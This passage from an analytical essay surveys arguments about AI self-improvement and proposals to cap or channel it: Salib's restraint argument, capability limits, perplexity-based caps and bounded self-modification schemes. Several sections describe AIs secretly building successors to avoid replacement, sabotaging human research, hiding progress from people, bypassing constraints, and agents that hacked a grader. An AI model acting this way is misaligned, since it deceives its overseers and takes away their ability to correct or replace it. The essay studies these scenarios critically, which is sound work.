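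Salib responded that copies and better hardware could also cause problems for the AI. An AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself would have to compete for metal with an exact copy, which would want to do the bending instead. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intend, as corporations do. Better hardware might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, and a mind running thousands of times faster might develop new priorities. But these arguments don't rule out modest steps. One commenter suggested that the AI could make copies that can't copy themselves and delete each one after its task, which would leave little time for their goals to diverge.

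In his replies, Salib suggested limiting the argument to "improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in the model's goals", and agreed that a small increase in processor speed probably isn't one. He expects the safer improvements to be less transformative, but excluding them from the argument still badly weakens his prediction of a plateau. A hundred copies running at ten times human speed would do a thousand years of human work in a year, and the AI could use that time to work on the alignment problem that was keeping it from improving itself further.

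Another reply is that an AI could prove some improvements safe. One commenter imagined starting with additions such as a calculator or a search engine, which might make the AI smart enough to prove the safety of deeper changes. This works well for a change that makes a program faster without altering its output, because if the AI proves that the new code always computes the same result, its goals survive even if nobody knows where they are stored. It doesn't work for retraining, whose purpose is to change the output. A proof that retraining is safe would have to show which changes in output leave the goals intact, and the AI can't state its goals precisely enough for that. The same difficulty arises in replies to *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, where one participant suggested that an AI could improve only the parts of itself that don't affect its values, and another asked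 how it would know which parts those are.

An AI might still have advantages over human alignment researchers. It could inspect itself and experiment on copies, as a participant notes in the forum discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement). It might also have the training method that produced it, which is known to yield a mind like its own, whereas people have no such method for making a machine with human values. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another forum post, adds that each AI in a chain of successors would only need to align a system slightly more capable than itself. These advantages make Salib's assumption of equal difficulty doubtful. They don't make the AI's task easy, since small errors could add up along the chain, and a successor that resembles its maker in most ways may still want different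 things.

Critics also object that simple goals are easier to pass on. A paperclip maximiser could then improve itself confidently, while an AI with complicated humane values would have to be cautious. Restraint would therefore mostly slow down the AIs that people have least reason to fear. This is a serious problem for Salib's argument if the AI's goal is an explicit formula, but much less serious if the AI learned its goals in training, because a simple objective function can produce complicated goals, as with the metal bender.

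### AIs that would go ahead anyway

An AI may recognize that improving itself could change its goals and still go ahead. If it is unsure of its own goals, it might reason that resources and survival will help with whatever it turns out to want. An AI with settled goals wouldn't find this persuasive, because a successor with different goals could use those resources against the original AI's goals. But a trained system may not have settled goals, and one that cares little whether later versions share its aims has no reason to wait.

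Even an AI with definite goals would weigh the risk of improving itself against the risk of waiting. Suppose it expects its company to replace it within months, and thinks the replacement has a one in ten chance of sharing its goals. If it could secretly build a successor with a three in ten chance of sharing them, it might do so, even though the successor probably wouldn't share them. Salib's argument shows that self-improvement is risky for the AI, but that is a reason to hold back only if waiting is safer, and waiting isn't safe for a system that people routinely replace.

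In 2010, Chalmers classed this kind of restraint as a "motivational defeater", an obstacle to an intelligence explosion that arises from what a system wants. His examples include AIs that people design to be disinclined to create better ones, and AIs "intelligent enough to realize that creating successors is not in their interests". He considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle to an explosion, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. A single AI that greatly values creating better AIs could undo the restraint of all the others. Chalmers thinks an explosion might well be inevitable if such an AI came first, but that existing AIs might be able to stop it if it came later.

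Salib is more hopeful about cooperation, because the first AIs able to improve themselves would be few and might show one another their code or, if they were exact copies, predict one another's choices. He concedes that showing code helps only if the other AI can interpret it. This is a problem for his view, because AIs that could read one another's goals well enough to cooperate might also be able to check a successor's goals, and would then have less reason to hold back.

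The forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes a related argument, partly addressed to future AI systems, that AIs should refuse to help build their replacements. One reader recalled a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, refused to improve themselves because they didn't think they could control the result. In another exercise, an American AI stopped contributing until its company put people it trusted in charge. People played the AIs, so these exercises show that the reasoning appeals to humans, but they are little evidence of how a trained model would behave. Other readers objected that a company could train a model not to refuse.

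Current models pose a problem for Salib's ranking too. They can explain the risk, as GPT-4 could, and they now do much of the work of building their successors. This doesn't refute him, because people direct that work and his prediction concerns AIs that have a say in it. But it shows that an AI can describe the danger without being disposed to avoid it.

### Whether growth would slow regardless

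Thorstad gives a separate reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, one that doesn't depend on an AI's goals. Chalmers's argument needs a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% improvement instead leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, even if the improvements continue forever. Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports the thesis with only one example, the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who worked when easy discoveries were still available.

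Research usually gets harder as it goes on. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling roughly every two years, but only because spending and staff rose enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

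So far, the evidence from 2026 points to acceleration, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had about doubled. That counts against the claim that diminishing returns have already cancelled out AI's help. It doesn't settle the dispute with Thorstad, who grants that growth can be fast early on and doubts only that it can continue through many orders of magnitude. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the pace would also double, but the acceleration would then stop. Restrictions could still fail well short of an explosion, because an AI needs only to get far enough ahead that people can no longer check its work.

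### Who would be in control

Salib's pause could be very useful because it would give people time to solve alignment. But the AI would decide when the pause started and ended. It would resume improving itself once it could align a successor with itself, whether or not either system was aligned with people, and it might not tell anyone it had found a way. Pu and colleagues ask whether a self-improving system changes its goals only with human authorisation. An AI that holds back for Salib's reasons could preserve its goals perfectly and still fail that test, because people may never have authorised those goals.

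A capable AI might also restrain people. Salib suggests that AIs could stop humans from building anything more capable by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from itself. The AIs would have a selfish motive too, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. The same sabotage would keep people from replacing a faulty AI with a sounder one, which would take away much of their ability to correct mistakes.

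Chalmers's other possibility is an AI that people deliberately design to be disinclined to improve itself. This comes closer to control, provided people can verify the disinclination and remove it when they choose. But the disinclination would then protect the public only for as long as the company that trained the AI wanted to keep it.

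## The view that capability should be capped or self-improvement withheld

People who doubt that anyone can choose an AI's goals correctly, or who don't want to rely on its caution, can limit what it can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "capability control" and contrasts it with "motivation selection", which shapes what the AI wants. If the limit holds, people can still fix mistakes in the AI's goals.

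### Weaker by design

Bostrom describes "stunting" as a form of capability control that restricts an AI's intellectual faculties or its information. Designers might run the AI on slow hardware, give it little memory, or filter the data that reaches it. Bostrom thinks stunting faces a dilemma. An AI that is stunted too little may be clever enough to make itself smarter, but one that is stunted too much is just another piece of ordinary software, and someone else's unstunted system could still start an intelligence explosion. Withholding information is also unreliable, because a superintelligent system given only facts about petroleum engineering might still learn about its makers from the design of its own code and circuits.

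Yudkowsky's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI that could be very powerful but doesn't improve itself. It would be made of algorithms that people already understand, and its advantage might come from scale, such as a very large computing cluster. People would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was working on. This design would make several safety problems much simpler, because the methods people use to read the AI's thoughts should keep working. A redesign could replace the representations that those methods depend on.

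The restriction still allows some learning. In the discussion under the entry, one participant grants that a neural network in training is, in a sense, improving itself, but points out that people still understand the algorithm afterwards. The design excludes changes that would prevent people from following what the system is doing.

Chalmers also considers limiting autonomy, with an AI that answers questions but has no goals of its own. He thinks it might pose fewer risks than an autonomous system, at least with a responsible person in charge, but he isn't sure that anyone can build a very capable one, because the best way to reach high intelligence may be to build general, autonomous systems. His doubt has since gained some support, as companies have turned chatbots into agents that pursue tasks because agents can do more of the work.

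### Limits proposed in 2026

Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an October 2026 conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials, nonprofit leaders and journalists, said people may want to limit how intelligent a future system can become. The conference rules prevented him from naming the speakers, and he says they gave few details. A strict enough limit would in effect ban superhuman AI, but it would need a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it.

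Newton suggests several forms a cap could take. Governments or companies could restrict the use of the most capable models in AI research, limit a system's computing power or the number of copies it runs, or bar companies from deploying models above a certain level. These measures would have quite different effects. Limiting the number of copies would not make each copy less capable, and barring deployment to customers would still let a company use the model internally, which is where self-improvement would happen.

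Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something milder in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow how fast they improve AI's capabilities, without halting training. He cites AI's growing role in building its successors and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan would first give outside evaluators employee-like access to each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

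Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also outlines legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which safety and security researchers may still use the model. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A separate rule would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not improved to match.

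A fixed wait matters little while each generation takes months, but much more if generations take days. If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four. In Chalmers's example of ever-faster redesigns, the wait would eventually take up most of the time. However, the wait limits only how often improvements come, so each one could still be very large. A company might also make many small improvements, none significant enough to trigger the wait.

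AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a different rule in June (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lab with the top-ranked model must not use it for work on frontier AI, but everyone else may. Howard says that the frontier then cannot advance "by definition", and that no lab gains a dangerous amount of power. He doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, but he argues that if the lab with the best model wants to, it should restrict itself first.

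An advantage of the rule is that it needs only a ranking, not an absolute scale of intelligence. But it wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. Suppose lab A's model scores 100 and lab B's scores 90. B uses A's model to build one that scores 110, and A then uses that model to build one that scores 120. The frontier has moved 20 points without either lab using its own top model. A lab could also keep its strongest model secret and out of the ranking. The rule would mainly make it harder for a lab to use its lead to extend it.

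Howard was responding to an Anthropic policy that restricted other people. The company had announced safeguards that would limit, without telling customers, how well Claude helped them develop frontier models, including with tasks such as designing AI chips. Anthropic expected this narrow limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison reports that the company abandoned the policy after an outcry from researchers.

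### Choosing what to measure

OpenAI's chief scientist made the most precise proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better prediction.

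*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Developers would commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence regardless of how much of the development AI does. He expects more transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

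Comparing perplexity across companies takes some care, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ to the same sentence, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. Their perplexities per token are 2^(20/10) = 4 and 2^(20/20) = 2, although they predict the sentence equally well. According to Davidmanheim, people at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think that a third party could create a shared dataset for these comparisons.

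Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might need to read the training code and data, and retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating, for example if it starts training models to predict several tokens at once.

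Perplexity, even when measured honestly, does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this as one of three objections to a limit based on loss in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. His figures, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compare OpenAI models on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127. A regulator who looked only at loss would have missed this 22-point difference.

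The same difficulty affects rules based on the size of a training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the same amount of computing produces different gains in capability depending on the training technique.

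A badly chosen cap could increase the danger. Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to depart from people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on, contributed to some recent incidents.

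Larsen and colleagues reply that these gaps make the proposal incomplete and are a reason to add further limits. They would welcome even a simple perplexity cap if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, because companies could amend a shared standard as problems appeared. Kaplan wants to track three other things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee their actions, and how companies allocate their computing power.

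Measuring more abilities helps only if each has its own limit. Suppose regulators cap a model's average score across ten abilities at 100. A model that scores 80 on nine of them and 280 on hacking averages exactly 100, so it would be legal. A separate limit on hacking would rule this model out, but regulators can apply such limits only to abilities that someone has thought to test.

### How a fixed program can grow

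Forbidding self-improvement altogether may not avoid the problem of measurement, because a program can become more capable without changing its core algorithm. Suppose the company from the earlier example freezes its coding agent's weights but lets it keep notes and save useful scripts. After a year, the agent has a thousand tested tools and a record of which methods work. With the same weights, it can finish jobs that it couldn't have started at first.

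A system may improve itself even if its designers intend it not to. Arbital gives the example of people, who can't rewrite their own brains but invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently. An AI might do something similar if the way it thinks differs greatly from the way it would like to think. It could also build a separate successor without changing its own code.

The company could extend the freeze to everything around the model by erasing the notes after each job and providing only approved tools. That closes the obvious route, but the agent then has to learn each customer's code from scratch every time. The agent might still leave something useful in the files it edits and find it there on the next job. Arbital mentions constant supervision as another remedy, but warns that some cases might slip through. The more thorough remedy is to build an AI that has little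 wish to think differently. This requires some of the same research on goals and self-modification that withholding self-improvement was meant to avoid.

A commenter on the entry makes the more basic objection that self-modification doesn't meaningfully differ from AI systems designing AI. He argues that if people can control this year's systems, using them to help design next year's shouldn't make next year's much harder to control, and if people can't control this year's, they have already lost. A reply cites Eurisko, an early program that achieved some self-improvement but didn't help its creator, Douglas Lenat, with any problem of control. The writer of the reply expects later AI to be equally unhelpful with alignment. The commenter accepts that capability research may be easier to automate, because researchers can test its results, while alignment work may need human judgment. But he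 sees no reason to think AI won't help with alignment at all.

Anthropic's project on weak supervisors only partly supports the commenter, because its agents had a score to aim for. If AI can advance capability much faster than it can solve alignment problems that have no such score, withholding self-improvement would still give people time to catch up.

### Whether a temporary limit is worth having

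Chalmers objects that someone will eventually build an AI without limits. His objection applies to all of these proposals, and competition between developers adds to the pressure to build one. The Arbital entry acknowledges that nobody knows whether an AI that doesn't improve itself could reach a decisive level of capability before one that does. Newton adds that the means of enforcing a general cap don't exist yet, and that no single company or country could impose one.

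A limit that eventually fails can still help if people make good use of the time before then. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

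The extra time might bring a risk, however, because researchers could keep discovering better training methods that the cap stops them from using. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. In a company video that Willison transcribes, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains that a discovery which makes training four times as efficient lets a company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, and that the gains from such discoveries multiply. A company that made two of them during a cap could afterwards use its old hardware to train a model that would once have needed sixteen times as much computing power. The sudden jump would be hard to study or prepare for, and anyone who stole the methods could make it too.

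Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap, because an overhang makes things worse overall only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the delay. People could also lift the limit gradually, or restrict research into better training methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power, with delays in deployment as his second choice. He also points out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

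People can raise or lower a cap, so they keep more control than they would over an AI with permanently locked goals. But without evidence about what would happen above the cap, they would have to either keep it indefinitely or guess whether to raise it.

### What people would give up

The main drawback is losing the benefits that more capable AI would have brought. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the second essay, he calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Withholding self-improvement also gives up any advance that people couldn't reach with the algorithms they already understand. Arbital notes that nobody knows how large that loss would be, which is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, has not confined its research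 to designs without self-improvement.

Safety research could also suffer, since a stronger model may be better at finding security flaws or testing other models. The exemption in Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this, but it is hard to apply because a better method of supervising a coding agent makes the agent safer and may also make it better at building the next model.

How much people lose depends on the kind of limit. If a cure needs a model above a hard cap, patients wait for as long as the cap lasts. If it needs a model ten generations away, and each generation has to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, the waits add about 20 weeks at most.

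## The view that improvement should be confined to approved paths

Caps depend on choosing the right measure, and goal restrictions depend on choosing the right goal. A process restriction requires less at the outset, because people judge each change as it comes instead of trying to judge a finished superintelligence. If every permitted change preserves an invariant, the invariant's protection extends to systems nobody has yet imagined.

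### Small changes on trial

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a working system built on this idea, using an architecture called AERA. Unlike the Gödel machine, an earlier design by co-author Schmidhuber, AERA does not require proof that a change is beneficial before making it. An AERA system gives each change little influence at first and increases that influence only if experience justifies it.

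The system starts from a "seed", a small amount of code that its designers write. It builds thousands of small models, each linking a cause to an effect. When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system writes new models that might explain the surprise. It scores each model by dividing its correct predictions by one more than its total number of predictions. A model that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 90/101, or about 0.89, while a new model that is right on its first attempt scores 1/2. Other things being equal, models with better scores run first, and the system eventually discards those with poor scores.

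Nivel and colleagues conclude that such a system needs no special protection against destructive rewriting. It can always add a model, because a new one has little effect until evidence supports it. It can always remove one too, since it does so only after seeing bad results and has several candidates ready to replace it.

Nivel and colleagues describe a system with "bounded autonomy". Its designers write its top-level goals, called drives, and it may never rewrite the code that manages its motivations, since that might let it escape the designers' constraints. Its mission and limited resources also limit what it can do.

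Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype by having it watch two people hold interviews about recycling in a simulated videoconference, where each appeared as an animated figure. The vocabulary was 100 words, and the prototype received no grammar. After about 20 hours of observation it could take either person's role, and the experimenters found no errors in its sentences, gestures or timing. When an interviewee deliberately talked for too long, it interrupted to keep the interview within its time limit, although it had never encountered that exact situation. This is good evidence that a system can learn a complicated skill through small changes. However, the experiment did not test the prototype's constraints, and the researchers say they have yet to show that the approach scales.

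Protecting the motivations from rewriting also leaves gaps. No sensor can detect whether a drive such as "keep operating successfully" has been fulfilled, so the designers write models that infer success from something observable, such as a reward from the owner. If the observable sign is a poor substitute for the real aim, the system can pursue the sign without rewriting anything. The design also lets an overloaded system lower the priority of some drives. Because a drive can be a constraint, the system might neglect a constraint that is still intact in its code.

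No outside operator can command an AERA system directly. It takes only "indirect instruction", which it weighs against what it already knows, as a person would. This independence helps it work for long periods without its designers, as they intended, but would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

### Teaching and testing

Three members of the group, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, later turned the approach into a general proposal called "experience-based AI" in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), shifting attention from proofs to education. They doubt that designers are wise enough to write the flawless utility function that a proof-based system would need. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports further objections to relying on proof: it requires idealised assumptions about the world, it runs into the Löbian obstacle, and finding a useful change that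 can be proved beneficial takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), a talk with the same title as the AERA report, requires a self-modification to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. If the coding agent from the earlier example devised a new way to fix memory errors, under these rules it would add the method alongside the old one rather than replace its whole debugging system at once. It would then try the method on a few jobs, record the results, and remove it if they were poor.

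Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, suggests other ways to slow a change. A company could run a new component at reduced speed, install it in only a few copies of the system, and keep some old copies running unchanged. He conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain this way, partly because a slightly changed version has no overwhelming advantage over the versions around it. He also thinks people will have to discover and refine the invariants as they go, rather than simply fix a list at the start.

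Steunebrink's approved path resembles a school curriculum. According to Kumar, he and his colleagues wanted to work out what to teach a system, in what order, and how to test its understanding. Depending on the results, the teachers would continue, repeat the lesson or rethink their approach. The system would still be weak, so mistakes would do little harm. Some tests would put the system under pressure to see whether it kept to its constraints.

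Because of this emphasis, Steunebrink disagreed with a draft principle under discussion at the conference where he spoke. The principle would have required any AI that modifies its own algorithms to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He called that approach wrong and unsafe because it neglects whether the AI understands how a chain of actions can end in an ethical violation, and he wanted people to "focus on the process, not the result".

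Steunebrink's own restriction is temporary, though. Teachers have to finish before the "deadline of control", his term for the point at which the AI could stop someone from pressing the off switch, by force or by persuasion. After that, he thinks, a much more powerful AI can be controlled only by itself. The approved path is therefore a way to reach the right goals, on which safety depends in the long run.

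The 2016 paper concedes that the system cannot delete a drive, but that careful programming cannot stop it from bypassing one, for example by operating on its own hardware. The approach therefore relies heavily on the proposed tests, which are supposed to reveal whether the system understands and values its constraints. But the tests would have to distinguish real values from a wish for approval.

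Trial periods have a similar weakness, because they expose only the faults that show up in the record. The Hyperagents instruction to skip certificate checks survived because it helped on the benchmark, and introducing it more slowly would have given it a longer record of success. Reverting a change also has limits, since removing a faulty method from the coding agent does not repair software customers have already installed.

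### Spreading improvement over separate services

Another way to restrict the process is to avoid having a single system that improves itself. Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can automate like any others. One system could propose designs, another could prepare training data and a third could test the results. Better tools would help produce the next tools, so improvement would be recursive even if no system edited itself.

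Drexler calls the outcome "comprehensive AI services". The range of services would grow until it covered almost everything people want done, including the development of new services. Agents would be among the products, but progress wouldn't depend on them. He argues that by the time anyone could build a powerful self-modifying agent, people would have little use for one, because the services would already provide what it could.

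Each service has a bounded task, and its developers can restrict the information and resources that reach it. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. A translation system benefits from knowing a lot about the world, but its task is still to translate. Developers can also improve a system in the laboratory and release a version that no longer learns. Several systems with different training can compete and criticise one another's proposals. People can guide and monitor the work from outside the fastest part of the research loop, so Drexler thinks oversight need not slow basic research much.

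The coding company could apply this view by forbidding its agent to change its own harness. One service would suggest changes to the harness, another would test them, and engineers would decide which to build. The company would have to keep the services separate, but it would not need to know the agent's deepest goals.

The division of labour between people and AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI matches part of this picture. But a single general model can now translate, write code, design experiments and review the results, and companies find it convenient to use it for all these tasks. Two services that run on the same model may share the same faults, which weakens the checks Drexler hoped competition would provide.

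Drexler grants that his model mitigates but doesn't solve the problem of controlling a general agent, that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Suppose one service may write any training data, a second may train any model on data it receives, and a third may deploy any model that passes a test. Even if each service is limited to its own task, together they can produce and release almost anything.

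### Five kinds of change

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the most exact treatment of this difficulty. It uses statistics to examine which self-modifications leave an agent able to learn reliably from data, and it divides self-modification into five kinds, called axes.

| Axis | What changes | Example for a coding agent | Effect on the rules it could learn |
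|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The training procedure | A new schedule of learning rates | Changes which rule it finds within the same range |
| Representational | The range of rules it can express | A larger memory for retrieved examples | Can widen the range |
| Architectural | The flow of information | An added planning module | Can widen the range |
| Substrate | The underlying machine and memory | A move to different hardware | Usually none, though too little memory can ruin learning |
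| Metacognitive | The way it selects and approves changes | A new test for proposed edits | Mainly filters the paths it can take |

In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent modifies itself when it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility, as judged from limited evidence. The agent resembles a Gödel machine but considers only immediate gains. Wang and colleagues describe a "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise the agent's present score while damaging the conditions for learning anything further.

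The central concept is the policy-reachable envelope. At any moment, the agent has a class of predictors, which are rules that take an input and return an answer, and training selects one of them. A self-modification can replace this class with a different one. The envelope contains every predictor in every class that the agent could reach by following its own policy for making changes. It is usually larger than the present class, but it excludes predictors that the agent cannot reach by a permitted path.

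The table's entry on memory rests on an example in which an agent must learn a cut-off, a whole number at or above which the right answer is "yes". An ordinary computer can do this easily. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't do it in general, because with enough possible cut-offs, two that call for different answers must leave it in the same state. Restricting a system's hardware too tightly can therefore destroy its ability to learn, including from correction.

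### When an agent can still learn

Wang and colleagues use a standard definition of learning called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). A class of predictors is PAC-learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor almost as good as the best in the class. The same number must be enough whatever distribution the examples come from.

Whether such a number exists depends on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that divide a line at one place and answer "yes" on one side and "no" on the other can give two points any combination of answers, but they can't answer "yes, no, yes" to three points in a row, so their VC dimension is 2. A class with a high VC dimension is flexible enough to fit many patterns, including patterns that are only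 noise.

The main theorem is that the predictors an agent can reach are learnable if and only if the VC dimension of the whole envelope is at most some fixed number K.

The "if" direction holds because a finite VC dimension limits the gap between measured and true error. With m examples and an accepted failure probability of δ, that gap is at most about √((K + log(1/δ))/m) for every predictor in the envelope at once, where K is the limit on VC dimension. The agent can therefore follow any permitted path, and its measured error will be close to its true error wherever it stops. Ten times the capacity requires roughly ten times as many examples for the same accuracy.

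For the "only if" direction, suppose the envelope has infinite VC dimension. Then for any number of examples m, there are 2m points that the envelope can label in every possible way. An agent that draws m examples from these points sees at most half of them. Every combination of answers on the remaining points matches some reachable predictor, so the examples give no information about those answers. If coin flips set the answers, the agent would on average get half of the unseen points wrong, which is at least a quarter of all the points. So for some set of answers, the agent's average error is at least a quarter, even though the envelope contains a predictor that gets them all right. This holds for every m, so no number of examples is enough.

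This describes the worst case. Large neural networks often learn far better than such bounds predict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because real data have helpful structure. An agent that crossed the boundary might still perform well for a long time, but it would no longer have the guarantee.

### A polynomial that keeps growing

To illustrate the theorem, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that uses the sign of a polynomial to classify numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative examples. The agent may switch between training methods, which changes how it searches among polynomials of the current degree. It may also raise the degree by one whenever that increases its utility. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the class of these classifiers has a VC dimension of d + 1 and becomes more flexible with each increase in degree.

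A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "positive" to the right of zero and "negative" to the left. The agent has 20 evenly spaced examples, but the leftmost and rightmost are labeled wrongly. A polynomial of degree 1 can match the correct rule exactly, but it then disagrees with the two wrong labels. Degree 2 lets the answer turn positive again at the far left, which removes one disagreement. Degree 3 also lets it turn negative at the far right, which removes the other. An agent that rewards itself for fitting the examples accepts both increases in degree. Its measured error falls from 10% to zero, while its true error rises from zero to about 10%, because it gives the wrong answer on the outermost twentieth of the range at each end.

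Suppose the agent has 2,000 examples, and 200 of them, scattered throughout the set, have wrong labels. Fitting an isolated wrong label takes two extra changes of sign. If nothing limits the degree and a closer fit keeps raising the agent's utility, the agent can raise the degree to several hundred and memorise the errors. Collecting more examples won't fix this, because they will include more wrong labels, giving the agent reason to raise the degree further.

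If people cap the degree at 3, the agent can change its answer in at most three places. It can't follow 200 scattered errors, so its best fit stays close to the correct rule. The cap guarantees that enough data will correct the mistake the agent made with 20 examples, but it wouldn't have prevented that mistake, which needed only degree 3.

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will raise their capacity forever, assuming that a suitable edit is always available and that the agent's utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity. Few designers would deliberately include such a bonus, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary agents will do the same. But any policy that allows unlimited growth leaves the agent without the guarantee, whatever motivates the growth.

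### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose keeping an agent on the safe side of the boundary with the Two-Gate rule, which accepts an edit only if it passes two checks.

The validation gate compares the old and new predictors on examples not used in training. The new predictor's measured error must be lower by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest measurement error the gate allows for and τ is the required improvement. Suppose the old predictor has a measured error of 0.30, ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02. The new predictor's measured error must then be 0.22 or less. In the worst case, the test overstates the old predictor's error by 0.03 and understates the new one's by 0.03, so their true errors are 0.27 and 0.25, and the edit still reduces the true error by 0.02.

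The capacity gate requires the new class of predictors to lie inside a reference family whose VC dimension doesn't exceed a cap. People must choose the family before anyone looks at the validation examples, and the cap can rise with the amount of training data. In the polynomial example, the family could be all polynomials up to degree 3.

An agent with only a capacity gate could accept changes that made it worse, while one with only a validation gate would eventually find an edit that did well by luck if it tried enough of them on the same examples. The fixed family solves the problem of lucky edits because ε then applies to every predictor in the family at once, including the lucky ones. The agent can reuse the same validation examples any number of times, as long as nobody uses the results to adjust the family or the thresholds. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true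 error by at least τ, and the final predictor is close to the best in its class.

This guarantee can require a lot of data. With the unspecified constant in the formula set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, an ε of 0.03 requires about 7,800 validation examples for polynomials up to degree 3 and more than a billion for a family with a VC dimension of one million. A company could apply the validation gate to a large language model now, but it would struggle to obtain the guarantee.

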